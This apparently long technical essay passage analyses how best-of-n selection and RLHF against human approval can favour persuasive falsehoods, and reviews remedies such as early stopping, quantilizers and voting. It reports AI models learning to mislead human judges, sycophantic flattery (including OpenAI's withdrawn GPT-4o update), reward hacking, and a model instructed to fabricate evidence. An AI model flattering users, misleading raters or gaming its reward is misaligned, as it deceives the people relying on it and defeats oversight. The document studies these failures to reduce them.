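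People tended to prefer the correction to the false paragraph, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false paragraph higher 45% of the time. When the correction was curt, such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the false paragraph higher 95% of the time. The difficulty levels are a rough guide, since Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true.

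The comparison favoured the false answers. Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 false paragraphs for each misconception and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections. Raters therefore compared a highly selected false answer with an ordinary true one.

In the running example, the best of 4,096 false answers would beat a random true answer more than 99% of the time. Even if each rater's opinion of each answer had random error with standard deviation 2, the false answer would still win about 90% of comparisons. But real raters mostly preferred the correction. Either the truth's edge on these misconceptions is far larger than 0.5, or human approval of the false paragraphs varies much less than the example assumes, or the paragraphs that the reward model ranked highest weren't the ones people found most convincing. The experiment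 doesn't show which explanation is right, but each is a reason not to apply the example's numbers directly to human judges.

Sharma and colleagues then applied best-of-n to the same misconceptions, using Claude 2's reward model to choose among up to 4,096 answers from a model instructed to deceive. Selection made the chosen answers more truthful overall. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the reward model still chose a false answer about 75% of the time at n = 4,096. A perfect selector would have done so only when the batch contained no true answer, which was about 25% of the time. The reward model therefore picked a true answer in only about a third of the cases where one was available.

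In a more ordinary test, selecting from up to 32 answers by a model without such instructions reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. The same reward model reduced them more when the conversation began with a request for truthful answers. People didn't judge the whole pool of answers in either test.

### Rater disagreement and lasting persuasiveness

Some of the variation in approval scores comes from the rater and some from the answer. One person may give an answer a 5 and another a 2 because of mood, taste or knowledge. But some answers would still score higher than others if thousands of people rated them. With k independent ratings per answer, the variance of an answer's average rating is

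$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{k},$$

where σ is the spread of lasting persuasiveness among answers and τ is the standard deviation of the rater noise. More raters shrink the noise towards zero and leave σ untouched.

Suppose the running example's spreads, 1 and 1.2, describe lasting persuasiveness, and each rating adds noise with standard deviation 2 to true and false answers alike. (The Bradley-Terry formula is equivalent to noise of about 1.3 per answer, so these raters are somewhat more erratic than that.) With one rating per answer, the total spreads become

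$$\sqrt{1+4}\approx 2.236 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{1.44+4}\approx 2.332.$$

The difference between them falls from 0.2 to 0.096, and n* rises from about 23 to about 700,000. The table shows the effect of increasing the number of ratings. Its figures are the author's calculations, not measurements, and assume that half of all answers are true.

| Ratings averaged per answer | Pairwise win rate | n* | True answers returned at n = 2 | True answers returned at n = 1,024 |
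|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 700,000 | 53% | 58% |
| 5 | 60% | 180 | 55% | 52% |
| 20 | 62% | 38 | 56% | 46% |
| No limit | 63% | 23 | 56% | 43% |

Averaging more ratings per answer makes the truth win more often at small n, but it also makes the reversal happen at a smaller n. With one noisy rating per answer, the winner of a large batch is usually an answer that happened to get a generous rater, so selection for lasting persuasiveness is weak and never reaches far into the range where false answers predominate. More ratings strengthen this selection at the same n, which helps the truth at n = 2 and hurts it at n = 1,024.

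A reward model is closer to the bottom row than to the top one. It learns from many raters' choices and gives the same text the same score every time, so its scores contain no new rater noise. Repeated scoring doesn't average out its own errors, because a model that overrates an answer does so every time. A user who picks the best of several answers by personal impression is closer to the top row.

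This assumes that raters disagree equally about true and false answers. If the noise has standard deviation 2 for true answers and 2.2 for false ones, n* is about 6 with a single rating, and adding raters raises it towards 23. A developer therefore needs to know the rater noise for true and false answers separately to predict the effect of adding raters.

In the quiz, the standard deviation of accuracy across people was 20.3 points when Claude argued for right answers and 31.2 when it argued for wrong ones. Each person saw only about five questions of each kind, so chance alone would have produced standard deviations of about 18 and 24 points. Removing the effect of chance leaves about 9 and 20 points from real differences between people. People seem to differ more in how they respond to arguments for wrong answers, although accuracy can also vary less around 82%, the average when Claude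 argued for right answers, than around 55%, the average when it argued for wrong ones. In log-odds, the two standard deviations are closer, at roughly 0.6 and 0.8.

### Lasting differences between answers

Selection acts on the variation between answers to the same question, but those figures describe people. Averages for true and false claims don't measure this variation, and neither do differences between questions.

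Jones and colleagues, who labelled the persuasion strategies in 3,563 conversations, come closest to explaining why some messages work better than others. When a model opened with flattery, the odds that it persuaded the participant were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had begun the conversation. Misleading statements were also associated with success. Models made them in 68% of conversations where they argued for a falsehood and in 5% where they argued for the truth. Both links to success are correlations, but they suggest how a few false answers could become unusually persuasive.

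Other variation among the false arguments is harmless. The models gave up their assigned position in 8% of the conversations where they argued for a falsehood, and in only one of 1,467 where they argued for the truth. On questions where the participant had started out disagreeing, they succeeded 8% of the time when they gave up and 71% of the time when they didn't. These failures widen the spread only at the low end, like the garbled answers in the earlier example. Nearly half of the failures came from the sourdough question, so much of this variation is between questions.

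In the human validation for *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), participants made 2,400 judgements of whether a claim was accurate, half of them on false claims. The claims kept the same content but appeared in their original wording or in one of five other framings, such as an emotional one or an appeal to consensus. Acceptance of false claims varied with the framing (p = 0.038), but acceptance of true claims didn't vary reliably (p = 0.23).

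If each framing had an equal share of the judgements, the test results imply that framing shifts acceptance with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points for false claims and about 2 for true claims. A larger spread for false claims would make selection dangerous, but this is weak evidence for one, since the difference could easily be chance. Six framings are also too few to show how persuasive the best of a thousand answers would be.

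None of these studies measures the upper tail of human approval separately for true and false answers. Doing so would take many true and many false answers to one question, with several raters for each answer. Researchers could then separate lasting differences in persuasiveness from rater noise, because an answer's persuasiveness affects all its ratings, while noise varies from rater to rater. With the numbers above, two people's ratings of the same answer would correlate at about 0.20 among true answers and 0.26 among false ones. Researchers could also pick the highest-scoring answers using half of the raters and score them again using the other half, so that lucky ratings wouldn't inflate the final scores.

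Even with all rater noise averaged away, such an experiment would need about 500 true and 500 false answers to measure a difference in spread of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05. The top 1% of each group would then contain only five answers. With five ratings per answer, a pool of 10,000 answers, the size Yano and colleagues used for their reward models, would need 50,000 human ratings for a single question.

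## What happened when systems were selected harder for human approval

Researchers can still select harder for human approval and see what happens to accuracy without an experiment of that size. Several teams have done so, and OpenAI accidentally did something similar with ChatGPT in 2025.

Accuracy can fall under harder selection for three possible reasons. False answers may already win more approval on average, so accuracy falls from the second draw onwards (a mean effect). True answers may win more approval on average while false ones get most of the highest scores, so accuracy rises before it falls (a tail effect). Or training may teach the model to write persuasive falsehoods that it almost never wrote before (a learned behaviour). Telling a mean effect from a tail effect requires measuring accuracy at several values of n, and detecting a learned behaviour requires comparing the trained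 model's answers with the starting model's.

### Picking the most persuasive of twelve replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most participants discussed one issue with a model that argued for an assigned position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group.

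The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a conversation would persuade the participant. They then used best-of-n selection at each turn. The persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies in the second study and 20 in the third, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted persuasion.

The table gives the effect of this step alone, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

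| Persuading models | Candidates | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B (study 2) | 12 | +2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) | −2.22 (−3.13 to −1.31) |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 (study 2) | 12 | −0.08 (−1.05 to 0.88) | −1.20 (−3.19 to 0.79) |
| GPT-4o (two versions), GPT-4.5, Grok-3 (study 3) | 20 | +0.80 (0.33 to 1.26) | −0.30 (−1.08 to 0.47) |

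The accuracy figures come from a version of GPT-4o with web search, which scored every checkable claim from 0 to 100. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. The model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Without selection, the Llama models moved people by 7.3 points. Best-of-12 selection raised that by about a third and made the models' claims slightly less accurate. For the commercial models, it had little effect on persuasion and no reliable effect on accuracy.

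Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a much larger loss of accuracy for a system that combines the most persuasive models, instructions and training methods. It would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and 30.0% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. That 14-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of selection strength, because the combined system also uses different models and instructions. For example, telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Only the figures in the table come from raising n while keeping the persuading model and its instructions the same.

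The Llama models most likely became less accurate because the reward model favoured replies with more claims. Selection added 1.15 checkable claims to the average Llama conversation, and across the three studies the number of claims was the best predictor of a model's persuasiveness. If a conversation has six claims, 75% of them accurate, and selection adds 1.15 claims that are 61% accurate, the share of accurate claims falls by 2.2 points, even though the reward model did not favour any claim for being false.

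Two other results suggest that the false claims were a by-product of dense replies and that people didn't prefer them. In one condition, the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent evidence whenever a fabrication would persuade better than the truth. Its claims were 2.5 points less accurate than under the ordinary instruction to use information, but it was no more persuasive (its effect was 0.7 points smaller, which could be chance). And once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, conditions with a higher number of inaccurate claims were not reliably more persuasive.

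This looks more like a mean effect than a tail effect. In the running example, best-of-12 returns true answers about 60% of the time, against 50% for a random draw, and selection does harm only after a couple of hundred draws. Here accuracy was already lower at n = 12. The whole conversation moved further from the starting model than a single best-of-12 answer would, because seven selections can add up to about 11 nats of KL divergence. But each reply was still chosen from only twelve candidates, so its claims came from roughly the top twelfth of the pool. The evidence is weak because the curve has only two points, and a steep tail effect that peaked at n = 2 or 3 would look the same.

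The accuracy figures also exclude conversations with no checkable claims, about a quarter of the Llama conversations. Since selection added claims, it probably brought in some conversations that would otherwise have been excluded. If those were less accurate than the rest, part of the 2.2 points reflects a change in which conversations the researchers could score.

The weak effect on commercial models fits the theory too. Selection only has an effect when candidates differ, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models give more uniform replies. The extra candidates in the third study should have helped slightly, since the best of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.63 for the best of 12. Yet persuasion rose only about a third as much as it did for Llama. Either the replies varied less or the reward model ranked them less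 well.

GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were in both studies, so their results come closest to testing the effect of more candidates on a fixed model. For GPT-4.5, selection added 0.06 points with 12 candidates and 1.27 with 20. For GPT-4o, it subtracted 0.15 points with 12 and added 0.27 with 20. All four estimates are too noisy to show a trend.

The researchers think their figures underestimate how much effect selection could have, because the reward model chose only among replies to the same instruction. Choosing among replies to several instructions would give it more varied options. It could also lower accuracy further, since the strongest models were least accurate under the instruction that persuaded people best.

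They also trained Llama directly on earlier conversations, mostly by larger models, keeping only the quarter in which participants had moved furthest beyond what their prior views and background predicted. This raised accuracy by 4.89 points, which may simply come from imitating better models. It raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could be chance. One participant's change of mind is a single noisy rating, so many of the selected conversations probably just had an easily persuaded participant. The reward model did better because it learned from the pattern across all 56,283 conversations.

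### An adviser with and without an opponent

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of selection depends on whether anyone argues back. A judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story the judge had not read. In the *consultancy* format, one model that had read the story argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. In the *debate* format, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. Both formats ran for three rounds, and a tool marked which quotations appeared in the story.

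The researchers made the advisers more persuasive with best-of-n selection. The adviser wrote n arguments, and GPT-4-Turbo, which hadn't read the story either, picked the one it expected a judge to find most convincing. When GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, its accuracy in consultancies fell as n rose. In debates, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. The next table shows accuracy at n = 16.

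| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Human judges of debates, who had not read the stories, did almost as well as people in earlier work who had read them and got 89% of such questions right. Even the single adviser helped at n = 16, but it helped less as selection made it more persuasive.

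Part of that harm is arithmetic. Let $a_T$ be the chance that the judge accepts the adviser's answer when it is right, and $a_F$ the chance when it is wrong. Since the adviser argues for each equally often,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}a_T + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a_F) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{a_T - a_F}{2}.$$

If an adviser always persuades the judge, the judge's accuracy is 50%, because the judge accepts whichever answer the researchers assigned. If the judge accepts right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 60%, accuracy is 60%. If the adviser then becomes more persuasive by 1.5 in log-odds for both right and wrong answers, the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 87% of wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 54%. Accuracy falls because the judge now accepts nearly everything, even though true answers keep the same edge of 0.98 in log-odds.

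Khan and colleagues report that advisers arguing for wrong answers gained more from selection than those arguing for right ones. This could be because false arguments vary more in persuasiveness, or because advisers with right answers started closer to the maximum and had less room to improve. Their trend line for consultancy can't show which explanation is correct, because they fitted it with an added point at 50% accuracy for an adviser who always wins.

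An opponent removes the problem of the judge accepting everything. In a debate the judge has to reject one side, so under the formula that Khan and colleagues use (Bradley-Terry on a different scale), accuracy depends only on the difference between the two debaters' persuasiveness:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(s_T - s_F).$$

In the same example, a debate judge would be right about 73% of the time. Adding 1.5 to both sides cancels out, so the judge's accuracy doesn't change.

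Selection raises accuracy only if it makes the true side more persuasive by a larger amount than the false side. If persuasiveness is normally distributed, that requires true arguments to vary more in persuasiveness than false ones. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of being assigned the correct answer grew as debaters became more persuasive. Rebuttal probably explains this. A false argument can be very convincing if the judge doesn't know what it leaves out, but an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage. This weakens the most misleading arguments the most, so fewer false arguments remain highly persuasive.

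Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about the reversal. First, the tournament behind the debate result compared 20 debaters built from four different language models, and the choice of model predicted persuasiveness better than n or any other setting did. Much of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from better models, which probably find better evidence, rather than from harder selection within one pool. Second, the researchers assigned the answers in advance, and selection chose only among arguments for an assigned answer. Half of the consultants' answers were false at every n. A chat product that uses best-of-n chooses between true and false answers, which is the step where the reversal would occur.

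A tail effect can't explain the fall in consultancy accuracy, because a tail effect should raise accuracy before lowering it, and accuracy fell as n rose. The fall could have come from advisers' growing ability to win whichever answer they argued for, or from false arguments being more persuasive on average. It can't be a learned behaviour, because selection left the models unchanged.

### Whether best-of-n can stand in for training

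In an online discussion of the paper, one reader said they had expected the researchers to train the debaters against the judge, and thought results from selection alone would generalise less. One reply called best-of-n selection a very good approximation to what reinforcement learning does. Another called it a reasonable approximation to a moderate amount of training, but expected real training to apply far more pressure and produce a wider range of persuasiveness.

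The cautious reply is consistent with the earlier comparison of the two methods at equal KL divergence. They gave similar shares of true answers when the model had changed only a little, but training can change it much more. Training can also make a misleading trick common even if the starting model hardly ever uses it, whereas best-of-16 makes any argument at most 16 times as likely.

In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on a similar reading task in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Language-model judges answered more accurately when the debaters had trained to win, but they found no such relationship for consultants trained to persuade without an opponent. The same year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the formats on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak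 LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier work. The benefit of an opponent has persisted under training, although its size varies, and the harm from a single persuasive adviser is less well established.

### Training that raised approval of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, comes closest to showing that training can teach a model to mislead people. They used reinforcement learning on two tasks: answering questions about stories from the collection that Khan and colleagues used, and solving programming problems. For the stories, the reward came from a reward model they had trained either for this task or on general human preferences. For the programs, it came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem. People with only a few minutes per item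 then judged whether the outputs were correct.

Training made the outputs more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the story questions and by 18.3 points on the programs. Each story question had two possible answers, and in one setup accuracy went from about 52% before training to about 50% after. If half of the answers are wrong, a rise of 24 points means people accept about 12 more wrong answers for every hundred answers given.

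That rise can happen even when training improves accuracy, so it doesn't show that selection favoured false answers over true ones. Suppose people in the running example accept any answer that scores above 1. Before training, they accept 20% of false answers. Ideal training at β = 1.14 raises the average score of false answers from 0 to 1.64, so people accept 70% of them. Yet the share of answers that are true also peaks at this β, at 57%. Training changes how many answers are false and also makes the remaining false ones more convincing.

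Researchers who later re-ran the code argued that the set-up made the result almost inevitable. They reported these problems:

- The reward models never saw the story during training, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was right and could reward only how plausible the argument sounded.
- The model in training saw only the opening of each story. By the critics' estimate, that opening was too short to settle the answer for 86–88% of the questions.
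- The trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.
- In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check.

The critics then repeated the story experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70% and no longer fell as reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and still didn't fall as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or the original instructions.

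The original researchers replied that flawed supervision was the point of the experiment. They argued that a reward model without the story reasonably imitates people who don't have time to check long documents. They added that training systems often cut long inputs, and that they hadn't rewarded deception or asked for it. They also maintained that misleading people was an unintended result, because the reward model's flaws were different from those in human judgement.

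The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. Raters who can't check an answer are a real problem, and hiding the story from the reward model is one way to study it. But the worry about strong models is that they know the answer and say something else. A model that can't see the relevant part of the story can only guess, so it has nothing to gain from honesty. The critics didn't repeat the human tests, the programming experiment, or the story experiment that used the task-specific reward model. So the finding that people accepted more wrong programs still stands, though its size is in doubt.

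The story result can be explained without a tail effect. If a reward model can't distinguish true answers from false ones, true answers have no average edge and the two groups' scores have about the same spread. The theory then predicts that approval rises while accuracy stays at the base rate, which is roughly what happened.

It is harder to say whether the models learned a new behaviour. Wen and colleagues describe trained models that picked evidence selectively and wrote programs that passed simple tests but were hard to read. The starting model may have done these things occasionally, and training could have just made them more common. Researchers could check by drawing best-of-n winners from the starting model, using the same reward, and showing them to the same people. If people accepted the wrong answers among these winners as often as they accepted the trained model's, selection from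 the original pool would explain the result. If the trained model's wrong answers were much more convincing at the same KL divergence, training would probably have added something new.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become much too eager to please. OpenAI wrote in early May that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions.

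OpenAI attributed the change partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed can favour more agreeable answers. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish the weight of the new signal or how often the model agreed with false beliefs before and after the update.

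In the running example, such a signal could do damage without any change in selection strength. Suppose the main reward gives true answers an edge of 0.5, while user ratings give false but agreeable answers an edge of 0.8. Adding the ratings with a weight of 0.5 leaves true answers with an edge of 0.1. If the spreads and β = 1.14 stay the same, the share of true answers after training falls from 57% to 46%, below the starting model's 50%. True answers still score higher on average, but their share now peaks at a β of about 0.23, far below 1.14. If the weight of the ratings were above 0.625, false answers would score higher on average.

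The first case is a tail effect and the second a mean effect, and OpenAI's account fits both. It also fits a learned behaviour, since training could have taught the model a general habit of agreeing, even on questions where no user had ever rated an agreeable answer. People noticed the problem quickly, but that doesn't show which explanation is right. Training makes rare answers common, so even a tail effect would soon show up in everyday conversations.

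Users' ratings may be especially weak evidence of truth. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, true answers were on average barely more persuasive than false ones among half-confident participants. People who ask ChatGPT whether a plan is sensible are often just as unsure, so a thumbs-up from them mainly shows that they liked the answer.

OpenAI's measures of approval did not reveal that the new model was sycophantic. The offline evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the model in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results. It has since said that it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

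## Selection rules that rely less on the single highest score

A developer who can't improve the approval score can still change how the procedure uses it. Some proposed rules stop selecting before it reaches scores where most answers are false. Others take the final answer from a group of high scorers instead of the top one. In the running example, true answers have mean 0.5 and spread 1, false answers have mean 0 and spread 1.2, and half of all answers are true. Best-of-n then returns a true answer 60% of the time at n = 8 and 43% at n = 1,024. A useful rule would return a true answer nearly 60% of the time without the developer having to know that 8 is the right value of n.

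### Stopping early

n* is the number of answers at which the best false answer roughly catches up with the best true one. Its formula requires the means and spreads of both groups' scores, which are unknown for a new question. Yano and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled scores. As answers arrive, their program fits a mixture of two normal curves to the scores and treats the curve with the higher mean as the true answers. It stops once it has drawn at least 32 answers, the curve with the lower mean has the larger spread, and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of answers drawn. It then returns the highest-scoring answer.

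The next table compares this rule with ordinary best-of-n when the planned number of draws is 8,192. The subset contains the cases in which selection did harm.

| Reward model | All cases, ordinary | All cases, early stop | Subset, ordinary | Subset, early stop | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
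| Skywork 8B (Qwen) | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The subset figures are weak evidence that the rule stops in the right cases, because accuracy in the subset falls as n grows, so any rule that sometimes stops early will help there. Stopping a random 28% of the Skywork 1.7B runs at n = 32, where subset accuracy was 15.8%, would have given a subset accuracy of about 7.0%, close to the rule's 7.9%. The overall figures are more convincing. Random stopping would have cut accuracy over all cases from 37.3% to about 36.0%, while the rule left it unchanged and saved as many draws. With the Allen Institute's model, the rule raised overall accuracy a little.

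Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five versions of an earlier stopping rule, using the same average compute for each. At 32 draws, all six were within about 0.2 percentage points of each other. At 1,024 draws, their rule reached 33.9%, against 32.2% for the best version of the earlier rule.

The rule treats the higher-scoring group as the true one, so it assumes that true answers score higher on average. In most of the cases in Yano's data where this assumption fails, false answers also have the larger spread, so the rule never stops and the user gets ordinary best-of-n with all its harm. In the other cases where it fails, which make up 1.4% of all cases, the rule can stop too soon and miss the recovery that a larger n would bring. Requiring the two means to differ by at least one point cuts that 1.4% to 0.4% and keeps about four fifths of the cases in which stopping could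 help.

A small edge also makes it hard for the fit to separate the scores into two groups. In the running example, the groups overlap so much that the combined scores look almost normal, with a skewness of only −0.11. A sample of 32 normal scores typically has a skewness of around 0.4 in either direction by chance, and the true asymmetry doesn't stand out until there are roughly 2,000 answers. At that sample size, best-of-n already returns a true answer less than 43% of the time. The reward models in Yano's tests separated true from false answers much more sharply, and the paper lists less clearly separated scores as an open problem.

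### Tuning the selection strength on labelled questions

If a developer has some questions with known answers, the simplest remedy is to try several selection strengths on them and keep the best. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turn this into an algorithm called HedgeTune, which uses answers that have both a reward-model score and a measure of true quality. It finds the strength at which average true quality peaks, which they call the hacking threshold. In their experiments, selection tuned this way avoided the decline seen with ordinary best-of-n.

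They tune two procedures besides best-of-n. One of them, soft best-of-n, draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where r is the answer's score. A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a large λ nearly always picks the top scorer. As n grows with λ fixed, the result approaches that of ideal reinforcement learning with β = λ. In the running example, λ = 1.14 therefore returns a true answer about 57% of the time, however many answers the procedure draws. A large n no longer does harm, but λ = 4 would lower that share to 18%, so the developer still has to choose λ well.

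Best-of-Poisson runs best-of-n with n set to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so the strength of selection can be adjusted continuously. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the outcome is within 0.007 nats of KL divergence of the ideal model trained by reinforcement learning with the same average score. Khalaf and colleagues get uniform scores by replacing each score with its rank, so the close match is to training on ranks, which favors the highest-scoring answers much less strongly than training on raw scores does. Best-of-Poisson can make an answer at most μ + 1 times as likely, whereas training on raw scores has no such limit.

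Selection strength is easy to tune if true quality has a single peak as selection strengthens. The curve of true quality can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose 20% of answers are true in the bottom half of the ranking, 80% from there to the 95th percentile, 20% from there to the 99.9th, and 90% above that. The share of true answers under best-of-n climbs from 47% to 65% at n = 4, drops to about 26% near n = 75, and then rises towards 90%. The curve turns twice because the share of true answers also changes direction twice along the ranking. With normal scores the curve turns only once, so searching for the peak is safe.

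The larger worry is that the tuned n may not suit new questions. The best n is about 8 when the false answers' spread is 1.2 and about 100 when it is 1.1. A developer who tuned n on questions with a spread of 1.1 and then used it on questions with a spread of 1.2 would get a true answer only about 54% of the time.

### Adapting the penalty to the tail

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the rule to the upper tail of the score distribution. They argue that a procedure should be optimistic and pursue high scores when the tail is light, since the outliers are probably good answers, and pessimistic when it is heavy, because extreme scores are then more likely to be errors. Their method penalises distance from the starting model with a Tsallis divergence, which generalises KL divergence with an adjustable exponent. It did better than rules with a fixed degree of caution on tests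 of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference, across a range of models.

This is a sensible defence against heavy-tailed errors, which can wipe out the benefit of selection. But the heaviness of the tail doesn't show whether the answers in it are true or false. In the running example, true and false answers both have normal scores, so optimism is right by this criterion, yet an optimist who draws 10,000 answers gets a true one 31% of the time. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving under heavy-tailed scores if the heavy tail comes from true answers. Pessimism would needlessly reduce accuracy in that case. No setting of the exponent can beat the running example's 61% ceiling either, because that ceiling holds for every penalty of this type.

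### Voting among several winners

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, observe that the answer best-of-n selects varies randomly from run to run. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions, best-of-64 selected the right answer between 10% and 90% of the time. If best-of-n selects the right answer more often than any other, running it many times and taking the most frequent result should be more reliable than running it once.

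Independent contests would need many more answers, so their method reuses one pool. It draws N answers, forms thousands of random subsets of m answers each (with repeats allowed), finds the top scorer in each subset, and reports the final answer that wins most often. The subsets have to be much smaller than the pool. With m = N, the pool's top scorer would appear in about 63% of the subsets and win each of those, so the vote would return the ordinary best-of-N answer. They also give a procedure for choosing m without labels.

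This method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of five benchmarks, three generating models and two reward models. When the researchers gave it the exact distribution of winners, which a real user wouldn't have, it gained 5 to 10 percentage points on mathematics questions.

Suppose the question in the running example has only two possible answers. A best-of-8 winner is true 60% of the time, so a majority vote among 101 independent winners, which takes 808 draws, gives the true answer about 98% of the time. A single best-of-808 winner would be true less than half the time. Voting helps only when winners are true more than half the time. Best-of-1,024 winners are true only 43% of the time, so a vote among enough of them is almost always wrong.

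With voting, the greater number of false answers also matters less when they disagree with one another. At a base rate of 10%, best-of-8 returns a true answer about 14% of the time. If the false answers all reach the same conclusion, that conclusion wins the vote. If they are spread evenly over ten different conclusions, each gets under 9% of the wins, and the true conclusion wins the vote with 14%. Voting therefore works best on questions with one correct answer and many possible wrong ones, as in arithmetic.

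Popular misconceptions are the opposite case, because the errors agree. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026) tested whether polling many language models, or one model many times, makes answers more truthful on question-answering and forecasting tasks with no easy check. It usually didn't, and the models often agreed with each other and made the same mistakes. The study didn't filter answers with a reward model before polling, so it isn't a direct test of Rakhsha's method. But a reward model would have to favour the truth strongly enough to overturn a shared mistake, and the one Sharma and colleagues tested mostly didn't on hard misconceptions.

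### Drawing at random from the top fraction

A different way to avoid the single highest score is to keep the top fraction q of answers and pick one of them at random. Jessica Taylor proposed this kind of rule for AI systems in general and called it a quantilizer. Its appeal is a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. An answer in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other answer becomes impossible, so

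$$\pi_q(y) \le \frac{\pi_0(y)}{q} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_q}[c(y)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[c(y)]$$

for any harm c(y) that is never negative. If the starting model does a certain kind of harm one time in 10,000, sampling from the top 10% does it at most one time in 1,000, however highly the score rates the harmful answers.

Applied to falsehood in the running example, the bound is useless. Half of all answers are false, and 0.5/0.1 = 5 is no limit on a probability. The bound matters when false answers are rare. On a question the model gets wrong 2% of the time, at most 20% of the top tenth can be false. For the example itself, one has to calculate the share directly:

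| Fraction kept | True answers returned | Highest possible chance of an answer that started at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 0.02% |
| 25% | 60% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 60% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 52% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 41% | 10% |

Picking at random from the top fraction of answers keeps extra draws from being dangerous. A developer who draws 10,000 answers and picks at random from the top 1,000 gets a true one 60% of the time, against 31% for taking the highest-scoring one. If a reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000, best-of-10,000 returns such an answer about 63% of the time, while a random pick from the top 1% does so at most 1% of the time. But the method doesn't make the truth win more often than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Its best possible result is just over 60%, about the same as best-of-8. The harm bound is no better, because best-of-10 and a random pick from the top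 10% both make any answer at most ten times as likely.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) derives the same rule from an optimisation problem. The objective is the average score minus a penalty on any probability an answer receives beyond M times what the starting model gave it. If the penalty is large enough, the best model is the starting model restricted to its top 1/M of answers. Drawing N answers and picking from the best N/M comes within 1/N of this model in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event).

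They describe this variant as provably free of reward hacking, which is true in the sense that their guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. But M still determines how high in the ranking the rule selects. With M = 1,000, the rule selects a true answer 41% of the time in the running example, and more draws only bring the result closer to 41%.

### The case for plain best-of-n

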